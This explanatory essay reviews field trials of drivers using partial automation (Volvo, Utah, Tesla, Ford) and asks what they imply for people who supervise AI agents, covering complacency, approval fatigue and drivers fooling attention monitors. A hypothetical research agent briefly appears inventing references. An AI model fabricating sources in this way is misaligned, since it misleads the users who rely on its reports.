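# What Long-Term Driver Experience with Partial Automation Suggests About Trust in AI Agents

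## What drivers and agent users are asked to supervise

Partial automation is the car industry's name for systems that steer and control speed together while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as editing files, running commands or operating a browser. The two work very differently, but both need a supervisor to watch the automation, check its work and correct it. Drivers have done this job for years, and psychologists were studying it in pilots and plant operators long before that. People who supervise agents are newer to it, so drivers' experience might help predict theirs. Krikorian (2026) drew a similar comparison for chatbot users in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*. How useful the comparison is depends on what each supervisor has to watch and when they can still intervene.

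### One motorway drive

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Partial automation is Level 2.

Suppose a driver joins a motorway on a dry afternoon with traffic moving freely. SAE Update (2022), a magazine from the same standards body, describes these as typical conditions for a Level 2 system. She presses a button, and adaptive cruise control holds her speed and the gap to the car in front while lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane. She may hardly touch the controls for the next forty minutes, but her responsibility has not changed. According to SAE's chart, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reprints, she is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety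 regulator NHTSA, summarises the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor."

The driver has to watch both the road and the system. On the road, she looks for brake lights, drifting lorries and debris. She also has to check whether the system is following old lane markings through roadworks, whether it is slowing for a stationary van, and whether it has dropped out halfway round a bend. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requires her to be ready to take control "with or without warning". This distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3, where the system drives and the person takes over on request. At Level 2, the absence of a warning is no evidence that all is well. Many cars have a reminder that makes the driver show she is paying attention, for example by turning the wheel slightly, but it doesn't tell her whether the system is responding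 to the van.

The driver can step in at any moment, and the wheel and brake work at once, but she may have only a second or two to act and cannot undo a collision. SAE Update noted that carmakers tend to advertise these systems as a convenience that relieves the monotony of driving. They do relieve the monotony of steering, but watching the road remains monotonous and arguably becomes more so.

### A bug fix and a research report

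Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that sometimes applies discount codes twice. The agent searches the code, edits four files, runs the tests, and tries again when one fails. It then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it goes into the project. Along the way, the agent may stop at a permission prompt, a request for the developer to approve an action, such as installing a package, before the agent carries it out.

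The developer gets more chances to step in than the driver does. He can correct the plan, refuse the prompt, interrupt the run, send back the pull request, or reverse the change after merging it. But he has to watch a great deal of text. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the inputs it passes to them, as well as the finished product, and point out that it all arrives faster than anyone can properly review it. Passing tests give limited reassurance, since they cover only what somebody thought to test.

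Office and browsing work is similar, except that the user's role varies more between products. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes several designs of the same agent, with the same tools, doing one research task on the use of generative AI in the United States. In the first, the user is an "operator", who plans the work and opens the browser while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. A "collaborator" shares an editable plan with the agent, is told when the agent hits a paywall, and can take over at any point, for instance on noticing that the agent is inventing references. A "consultant" also leaves the planning to the agent. Consultants can comment, pause the run and request changes, but they may not be able to take over directly. Two more roles, "approver" and "observer", apply to agents with even more autonomy.

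The essay treats the user's role as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. SAE's levels likewise describe who does what, so a Level 2 car may drive well or badly. On the essay's scale, the motorway driver has a collaborator's power to take over instantly, but for most of the journey she contributes about as much as an observer.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use "trust" both for what a supervisor thinks of a system and for what the supervisor lets it do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, called the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. Trust is the belief that the system will do the task properly, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the supervisor leaves to the system. Trust affects reliance but does not determine it, because workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system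 on also play a part.

Trust and reliance can therefore differ. A driver may say in a survey that lane centring is excellent but never use it, because her twelve-minute commute has so many junctions that engaging the system takes more effort than it saves. A developer may have low trust in his agent and still rely on it heavily. He rates it as careless in a questionnaire, but with a release due at five o'clock, he merges its forty-file change after reading two of the files. Someone who saw only his questionnaire answers would underestimate how much he relies on the agent.

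Calibration is how well trust and reliance match what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. For distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They also describe two properties of trust that matter for any system whose abilities are uneven or changing. Trust has good resolution if it changes noticeably when the system's capability changes. It has functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions, as when a driver trusts the car on an open motorway but not in roadworks.

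AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) combines seven annual surveys of about 1,800 to 2,200 people each, weighted to represent the country. It covers licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of vehicle automation, and everyone first watched a video explaining the levels. Over the period, trust in Level 2 to reduce the likelihood of a crash rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5, where the car drives itself, fell. The share of drivers who would be most comfortable owning a Level 2 car ranged from 20% to 26% and grew significantly over time, while the shares for the other levels showed no significant trend. Worries about Level 2 declined on every item, but in 2025, 44.0% of drivers were still very or extremely concerned about over-reliance and 47.2% about malfunction.

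A smaller group of 316 drivers answered both an early survey (2019 or 2020) and a late one (2024 or 2025). Of those who first preferred Level 4, 56.9% later preferred a lower level, as did 57.1% of those who first preferred Level 5, with most moving to Levels 2 and 3. About half of those who started at Levels 0 and 1 moved up. The public may be converging on partial automation, but people who start at either end of the scale can only move toward the middle, so some of this shift would appear even if answers were partly random. The Foundation cautions that this group may not represent US drivers.

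The survey series shows that the form of automation US drivers have come to trust more is the one that requires constant human supervision. Its larger limitation is that it provides little evidence about the effects of experience, because it did not follow people through years of using a Level 2 car, and many respondents may never have driven one. It also measured trust but not reliance. Rising trust is not necessarily overtrust, since the cars may have improved just as fast.

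### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned designers about the work they leave to human operators, mainly in industrial plants. She argued that designers see the operator as unreliable and automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machinery and take over if it fails.

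Automation makes it harder for operators to take over when needed. Manual skills fade without use, yet a takeover tends to come when something is already wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

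Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research into the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events during a long spell of watching. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

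Supervision is also difficult when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, because the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. This problem is probably worse with agents than with cars, because most drivers can see where the lane is, while a user who gives an agent a job beyond their own competence may have nothing to compare the answer with. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument directly to agents and claim that long use weakens the skills needed for oversight. Theirs is a position paper, so this claim still needs testing against what agent users do.

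People lose vigilance when too little happens. Frequent prompts or warnings can lead to a different problem, habituation, in which people respond less strongly as they are repeated. Drivers can habituate to attention reminders, and agent users to permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who have approved so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them.

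Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. A supervisor who checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one may simply be well calibrated. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature and moved away from treating complacency as a character flaw. They concluded that it appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The supervisor's limited attention goes to the task that will visibly suffer without it. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

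This mechanism is separate from the vigilance decrement, which requires only time and tedium, not a second task. A rest break might restore a tired watcher but do nothing for someone who is answering email while the automation runs. Since agent users rarely watch a run from start to finish, Parasuraman and Manzey's account seems the better starting point for them, although their review came out four years before the SAE levels and long before coding agents.

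The theory predicts complacency where a system is highly but imperfectly reliable, where the supervisor has seen few failures, and where other tasks compete for attention. The first two conditions can occur separately, because the number of failures a supervisor has seen also depends on how long they have used the system and whether its errors are visible. An ordinary commute can meet all three conditions, as can a working day with an agent, where the competing task is often the work the agent was supposed to free the user to do.

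Better automation can reduce the number of uncaught failures even if it makes users less alert, but much of the benefit may be lost. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails on 1 task in 100, and an alert user catches 90% of the failures. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent fails 100 times and 10 failures get through. If the agent improves tenfold, it fails only 10 times, but a user who has relaxed and now catches 30% of failures still lets 7 through. Only 1 would get through if the user had stayed alert. Whether real supervisors relax that much is an empirical question.

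### When a driving finding carries over

A finding about drivers carries over to agent users if the conditions that produce it in cars also hold for agents and researchers have measured the same pattern in people who use agents.

Neither test is enough alone. If drivers watch the road less in their third month with a system than in their first, similar conditions are easy to find in a developer's week. But they only let us predict that developers will read an agent's code less closely over time, until someone measures how closely they read it in month one and month three. A matching decline would not be enough either, because developers might read less when the agent has improved or when a manager wants twice the output. The resemblance to drivers would then be a coincidence, and the remedy would be different. Other driving findings will fail the first test. For example, how quickly a person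 can get their hands back on the wheel matters a great deal at motorway speed, but a similar delay hardly matters for a pull request that can wait until morning.

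## Weeks of driving with lane centring: trials that disagree

The claim that drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation rests on a handful of field trials. In most of them, researchers put cameras in a few cars, lent the cars to volunteers for four to eight weeks, and compared the drivers' behaviour at the start and end of the loan. Drivers generally did more things besides driving as the weeks went by, but the trials' results conflict on whether the automation was the cause.

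### Ten drivers in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran one such trial with MIT's AgeLab. Twenty volunteers in Massachusetts each had a car for a month. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. The other ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only, so they still had to steer. The researchers treated taking both hands off the wheel, using a phone or adjusting the console controls as signs of disengagement.

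According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), volunteers at first showed little or no difference in disengagement between driving manually and using either system. After a month, the Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

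IIHS later replaced both figures after finding errors in the coding of the Volvo footage. The increases were larger after recoding, at more than 3 times and 17 times. IIHS also dropped the Evoque drivers, whose data contained no apparent errors but had not gone through the same checks. This removed useful evidence, because the Evoque drivers had seemed to look at and pick up their phones more as they got used to cruise control. If so, attention can slacken even in people who still have to steer. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) therefore cover only the ten Volvo drivers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They found that these drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or manipulate a phone with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but were no more disengaged with cruise control alone.

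It is not clear what the 17 refers to. IIHS's correction presents it as a comparison with the beginning of the trial. But Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, re-analysed the same ten drivers and got 17 for a different comparison. In the last two weeks, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist were about 17 times the odds in manual driving, and nearly 10 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare behaviour, "17 times the odds" and "17 times as likely" come to much the same thing.)

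Either ratio makes the change in behaviour sound larger than it was. Hands-free driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on, but the analysis covered only 1.6 hours of the ten drivers' combined use in the first fortnight and 1.0 hour in the second. Their hands were off the wheel for a total of about half a minute in the first fortnight and just under four minutes in the second.

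### Two more groups, and two software updates

The 2024 follow-up added 19 drivers, bringing the total to 29. It also widened the definition of distraction, "visual-manual activity", to include eating, grooming and reaching for things as well as using a phone or the car's controls. The researchers excluded footage too dark to read, and all driving below 25 mph or away from limited-access roads, the US equivalent of motorways.

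During the trial, Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice at routine services, without the researchers asking. The researchers therefore grouped the drivers by software version. Group A, the original ten, drove before either update, group B drove between the two, and group C drove after both. Each cell in the table gives weeks 1–2 first and weeks 3–4 second.

| Group | Analysed hours with Pilot Assist | Time on visual-manual activity, manual driving | Time on visual-manual activity, Pilot Assist |
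|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first fortnight, and more distracted with it in the second. This fits the idea that people start out wary and relax once nothing goes wrong. Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, and remained at about that level.

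The increases in the first two groups are less certain than the percentages suggest. Group A's odds of visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist rose about 3.3-fold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 (no change) to 11. Group B's rose about 4.4-fold, with an interval from 1.2 to nearly 16. Almost all of group B's increase was in eating, grooming and similar tasks, which went from 1.1% of Pilot Assist time to 24.0%, while its use of electronics fell. But group B had only 36 analysed minutes with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, across ten people, so that 24.0% is about nine minutes, and one person's long meal could account for a good part of the increase. Group B spent slightly fewer minutes distracted with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first, because it used the system so much less.

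That drop in use may also have changed the mix of drivers using the automation. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously, decided they didn't care for it and stopped. If the cautious drivers stop, the remaining Pilot Assist hours come from less cautious ones, and the group's average distraction rises even if no individual has changed. The statistical model allowed for repeated observations of the same driver, but that does not hold the mix of drivers constant.

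Group C's cars had received two software updates, which may explain some of the group's behaviour. After the first, in June 2017, a researcher who knew the cars found that the steering stayed on almost continuously along a 60-mile route where it used to drop out, for example in tunnels, on sharp curves and past exits without lane lines. Volvo said the updates also let drivers steer more themselves before lane centring dropped out. The second update, in July 2018, changed the attention reminders. The icon now showed two hands on a wheel and turned from amber to red, and the sounds became more insistent. Group C's spells of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist averaged about four seconds, against 11 for group A in the second fortnight, and Volvo's representatives thought that shorter spells fitted the changes they had made. Even so, drivers in group C had their hands busy with other things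 a third of the time.

But the software was not the only difference between the groups:

- **Recruitment.** Groups A and B commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of highway each way. For group C, the researchers asked instead for at least 100 highway miles a week.
- **Training.** Groups A and B heard mostly about where the system works and what its limits are. Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it before trying it.
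- **Timing.** The groups drove in different periods between late 2016 and mid-2019, while Massachusetts was debating a ban on handheld phones, which may have affected how people used them.

Any of these could have made group C keener on the automation, more relaxed with it, or both. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan said of the differences between the groups that "we couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes".

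In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) put more weight on how much group C drove in the conditions that suit the system. The hours in the table support them. Group C's drivers averaged two analysed hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while group A's averaged 16 minutes over the whole month. Both groups' real totals were higher, because the analysis left out night driving and other roads. If familiarity comes from hours of use, group C may have changed in the same way as the others within a few days, too early for a two-week average to show it.

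This matters for agents too, because the amount people use them varies even more. A developer who runs a coding agent all day could have more experience after a week than an occasional user has after three months. A study that groups them by sign-up date might miss the change in both.

### Utah: the same commute with the automation off

None of the Volvo groups had a proper control. Drivers chose when to turn on Pilot Assist, and they presumably did so where driving was easy, which is also where people feel free to eat or pick up a phone. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem better.

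The University of Utah trial, funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, had 30 drivers aged 18 to 55, none of whom had used partial automation before. Each took home one of five cars (two Tesla models, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan) and commuted in it for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, they drove two interstates near Salt Lake City, the straight, busy I-15 and the winding, mountainous I-80, with a researcher in the car. They drove each road both manually and with the automation on.

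On these test drives, a device taped to the driver's forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the steering wheel. The more mental effort the driving takes, the slower the response should be. The researchers also used scalp electrodes to measure one type of brain activity that rises with mental effort and another that falls when people are visually engaged.

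Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on. On the straight road, before the weeks of commuting, the average response took 431 milliseconds in manual driving and 476 with partial automation. So supervising the car seems to have been harder work than driving it, as Bainbridge would have expected. After the commuting weeks, the times were 419 and 439, so the extra delay fell from 45 milliseconds to 20. On the mountain road, the delay barely changed, from 48 milliseconds to 45.

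Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers initially paid more attention to the road under automation, and that this attention declined with practice on the easier, straight road. Even at the end, responses on that road were slower with automation than without, so by the researchers' interpretation drivers were still paying more attention than in manual driving, though less than at first. It's debatable whether a slow response means attention to the road. The driver's mind is busy, but possibly with what the car is about to do rather than with the lorry ahead. The brain recordings don't resolve this, because they showed no significant effect of automation or of the weeks of practice.

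The commuting weeks had the more valuable design. The researchers told drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week, then compared that day with an ordinary day in the same week with similar weather. The people coding the video taped over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, and removed the tape for a second pass only after they had recorded everything the driver did.

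Drivers using automation texted more and did more secondary tasks overall than when they had chosen to drive manually. Compared with days when the researchers had told them not to use it, the only clear difference was that they listened to the radio more. They also showed more visible signs of tiredness than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the no-automation days.

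The drivers' choices explain much of the gap. They used the automation for more than 70% of their highway commuting, but less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks. The stretches they drove by hand were therefore harder, and people are less likely to text in difficult conditions. Anyone who compares automated driving with the remaining manual driving will tend to blame the automation for distraction that is partly due to easier conditions.

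Handheld phone use and other visual-manual tasks increased from week to week, both on days with automation and on days without it. Strayer and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable multitasking in these cars. They may also have stopped thinking about the cameras.

The null result does not rule out a moderate effect of automation. On most measures of distraction, the no-automation days fell between automated driving and self-chosen manual driving, and 30 drivers may have been too few to reveal a difference. Attention reminders, which occur only with the automation on, also became more frequent over the weeks. In three of the four makes of car, a reminder meant that the system had not detected enough force on the wheel. In the Cadillac, it meant that the driver's eyes had left the road. Some drivers got several reminders a minute and treated them as a nuisance to silence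 with a light touch on the wheel. IIHS examined this habit more closely in a separate trial of the Tesla Model 3.

### Owners and borrowers

Volunteers who borrow a car for a few weeks may behave differently from owners, and perhaps better. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) reports a comparison by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which had video of both groups. One dataset covered 30 people driving their own cars for about a year, and the other covered 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks.

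The owners had 50% higher odds of doing a secondary task when speed control and steering assistance were both on than when they were driving manually, and 80% higher odds of doing a visual or manual one. They also looked away from the road more often and for longer with both systems on. The borrowers, by contrast, were more distracted when driving manually.

The Virginia Tech researchers suggest that drivers pass through phases. In a novelty phase, they watch the system closely while they learn and test it. Later they adapt, and may come to over-rely on it. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial fit this pattern well, as does the Utah finding that the extra mental effort shrank with practice. Group C fits if its drivers went through the novelty phase very quickly.

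The comparison can't show that anybody moved from one phase to the next, because the owners and the borrowers were different people. The owners had chosen to have these features and presumably liked them. The borrowers had received detailed training, while the owners had no formal introduction. Although the owners' data covered about a year, the published comparison is between driving with the automation on and off, not between their early and late months. It also used manual driving that the drivers had chosen for themselves as the baseline, which gave misleading results in Utah. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, by Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, used the same kind of baseline and found that drivers spent more time on secondary tasks with the automation active than with it available but off.

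Surveys reach more experienced users but rely on self-reports. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli at IIHS surveyed regular users of partial automation about their habits and expectations. Citing that survey and interviews with Tesla owners, Reagan and colleagues conclude that the potential for misuse appears to extend across carmakers' systems, but to significantly different degrees. If so, a finding from one make of car may not apply to another, and applying it to a coding agent requires even more caution.

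### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Volvo researchers coded what drivers did with their hands. A driver can hold a phone while looking at the road, and in group C holding a phone was the most common visual-manual activity, at 9% of all driving time, while manipulating one took up 0.5%. The reaction task in Utah measured how busy a driver's mind was, with a researcher in the car and electrodes on the driver's head. Drivers were unlikely to eat under those conditions. The same person could quite possibly find supervising the automation tiring when observed and use it as a chance to eat breakfast when alone.

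The trials disagree, though, about whether automation makes people more distracted than they would otherwise have been on the same road. The Utah result deserves more weight than the others because the days without automation were chosen at random. The Volvo data also give it slight support, since distraction in manual driving rose significantly in groups A and C between the first fortnight and the second. Some of the increase in distraction that the Volvo trial attributes to Pilot Assist may therefore be a general effect of people getting used to an unfamiliar car.

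However, group C did visual-manual tasks about twice as often with Pilot Assist as without it in the first two weeks, and an easy road seems unlikely to explain all of that difference. The most reasonable conclusion may be that familiarity with the car leads people to do more other tasks while driving, and that lane centring adds to this by an unknown amount for some drivers and some systems.

Studies of agent users will have the same baseline problem. People tend to give an agent the tasks they think it can manage and do the awkward ones themselves. If they check the agent's work less thoroughly than their own, part of the difference will come from the tasks. One randomly chosen day each week without the agent, or with tasks assigned by chance, would help separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the tasks.

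### "Long-term" usually means a month or two

Most trials of how drivers change over time have been short and small. The Volvo trials lasted four weeks and had 29 drivers altogether. The Tesla trial lasted about as long and had 14. The Utah trial lasted six to eight weeks, but only 12 of its 30 drivers supplied video for the eighth week. Strayer and colleagues cite one 12-week study, by Stapel and colleagues (2022), in which people used the automation for 57% to 63% of their highway driving, and use did not decline over the period. This shows that drivers didn't get bored of the automation, but not how closely they were watching.

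Newer publications do little to fill the gap. The 2025 Volvo paper uses the same four-week data as the 2024 report. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with users of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that can handle whole journeys under supervision. One interviewee had driven "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip by hand. Others described changes in their attention and confidence, and one of them felt nervous when returning to manual driving. These accounts sound like the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, and they may show the effects of several years of use. But they are recollections, and there is no video from the first month to compare them with.

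So driving studies provide much more evidence about how people get used to automation than about drivers who are already used to it. Four weeks is probably long enough for the novelty to wear off, but it is far too short for most drivers to encounter a rare failure, and perhaps too short for them to stop expecting one.

### Complacency or sensible adaptation

Drivers who become less attentive may be correcting an excess of caution rather than growing complacent, because newcomers may well begin by checking more than the failure rate and the stakes warrant. This could be true of a driver who grips the wheel and stares at the lane markings for her whole first week, then eases off.

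Some of the Utah findings look like this kind of adjustment. Drivers used the automation less when conditions were poor. With practice, they relaxed on the straight interstate but hardly at all on the winding one. Their questionnaire answers are harder to interpret. Among the 20 who completed all four surveys, trust in the automation rose from 3.25 to 3.75 on a five-point scale, while their surprise at how often it malfunctioned stayed about the same. They reported doing more unrelated activities with the automation on, but also being more focused on the road, which is hard to reconcile. The share of driving they did with the automation on, one measure of reliance, stayed flat even though their trust rose.

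Paying less attention on easy roads is sensible only if drivers can tell from the road when the automation is likely to fail. They can see roadworks and snow from a distance. A stationary van on a clear, straight motorway is harder to anticipate, and a driver who pays less attention when the road looks easy will be least attentive when she meets it. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2023) in which people using partial automation took up other tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

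None of the field trials compared drivers' attention with how often their cars failed, so their results can't show whether a particular driver was complacent. Suppose two people each spend 20% of a commute eating. One eats on empty stretches and puts the food down as soon as brake lights appear ahead, while the other eats whenever he is hungry. The trials would record the same percentage for both. Similarly, when code reviewers approve more of an agent's pull requests over several months, the increase could reflect complacency or good work by the agent.

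The Virginia Tech data come closest to showing the consequences of distraction, because the researchers also counted safety-critical events in the video. The rate of these events was significantly higher with the automation on among the borrowers, who were less distracted when using it, but not among the owners, who were more distracted. Secondary tasks did not significantly affect the rate in either group. With only 45 events under automation among the owners and 24 among the borrowers, the study could easily have missed a real danger from distraction. Still, the owners may have learned which situations their cars could handle, while the borrowers were still learning, possibly by testing the system's limits in traffic.

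## How Tesla drivers learned to answer the attention reminder

Some of the Utah drivers silenced attention reminders with a light touch on the wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) looked at this habit more closely in *Finding windows of opportunity*. The researchers, from IIHS and MIT, lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The volunteers, 12 of them men, first had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road.

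Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It checked this with a torque sensor, which detects turning force, so a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it may not register. The cars also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot didn't use it to monitor them at the time.

### From a silent icon to a lockout

The first reminder is silent. The central touchscreen, the car's only display, shows a small grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and the message "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel". If the driver does nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turns red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds. Two more tones follow, and then almost at once a continuous one. The car then slows down, and the driver can't use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip. The timing varies with the situation,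 and in three cases the sequence went straight from the silent icon to this lockout.

Drivers can stop the sequence of warnings by nudging the steering wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk, none of which requires looking at the road. In the trial, drivers ended about two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they did so with a knee or some other part of the body.

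The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, although some drivers got far more than others. All but 72 of the warnings ended at the first, silent stage, after three seconds on average. Sixteen of those 72 ended in a lockout, and four drivers had all 16. One of them had 12, and after three of these tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, once within two seconds.

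In about half of the first reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands. Some of these drivers may have thought that holding the wheel was enough, as Tesla's rule implied. If so, they were learning from the reminders that they had to nudge the wheel, and that a nudge was enough.

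### More reminders, fewer escalations

Mueller and colleagues estimated how often warnings occurred in each week of the trial. The table shows initial reminders that did not escalate, warnings that did, and the number of lockouts.

| Week | First reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalations per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
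| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. The rise is more certain because it is based on thousands of events. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in escalations is 23% to 83%.

The researchers also coded what drivers did during each warning and in the ten seconds before and after it. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings in week 1 and 43% in week 4. Around first reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took a little under three seconds to put one back in both weeks, but in week 4 they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder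 ended.

IIHS said many of these drivers had mastered the timing of the reminders. They probably used the first reminder, a silent icon, as a cue to nudge the wheel, since that reminder became more common. They had little reason to do otherwise, because many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike measures such as a lockout, according to an earlier survey cited by Mueller and colleagues. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

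The first reminder also took drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before it appeared, but only 56% of the time while it was showing, mostly because they were looking at the screen. Afterwards the figure rose to 74%. Drivers could do everything the system required by glancing at the icon, nudging the wheel and looking up again, but they probably saw less of the road than they would have without the reminder.

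The reminders changed behaviour partly for the better. Escalations became rarer, and these follow long spells of disengagement, which are more dangerous than short ones. But by week 4, drivers were getting about 25 extra first reminders for every escalation they avoided. IIHS points out that short lapses may become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The trial can't show whether this happened, because the researchers coded only the moments around warnings and didn't measure crash risk.

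### What 14 drivers can show

The study included only 14 people, all driving the same model of car, which is a small basis for conclusions about drivers in general. The lockout results depend mostly on one person. The cars ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study, and the researchers did not examine whether the updates affected behaviour. They also could not code glances for about a third of the first reminders, for reasons such as darkness and sunglasses.

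As in the Volvo and Utah trials, the volunteers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to the automation, so some of the increase in looking away might have happened without reminders. The case that drivers learned the sequence itself rests on the combination of results, because general relaxation would explain why they took their hands off the wheel more but not why they let fewer warnings escalate.

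### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera can measure where the driver is looking, which is closer to attention than steering force is. Tesla has since added its cabin camera to Autopilot's monitoring. In an early test described in InsideEVs' *CR*, Consumer Reports found that drivers could still use their phones with Autopilot on, and could turn Autopilot on with the camera blocked.

Other carmakers had gone further, but IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reported that none of the 14 systems it rated met all of its driver-monitoring requirements. Ford's systems came close, immediately alerting the driver if something covered the camera lens or the driver's face, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with another task.

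Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed other gaps in Ford's monitoring. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, covers both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the central console three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

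Ford's software issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds straight, and each glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore classed him as attentive right up to the impact. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road, and he received two alerts in that time.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford's driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

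Pnina Gershon, one of the researchers on the Tesla trial, calls such brief glances "check behaviors". In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), she compares them to quick touches of the wheel, since both can satisfy a monitoring system without restoring attention. The San Antonio crash shows that this can happen, but not that the driver had learned to do it. He was following directions to a charging station and may just have been looking back and forth between the map and the road. To find out whether people learn to time their glances, researchers would need to run a trial like the Tesla one in cars with camera monitoring.

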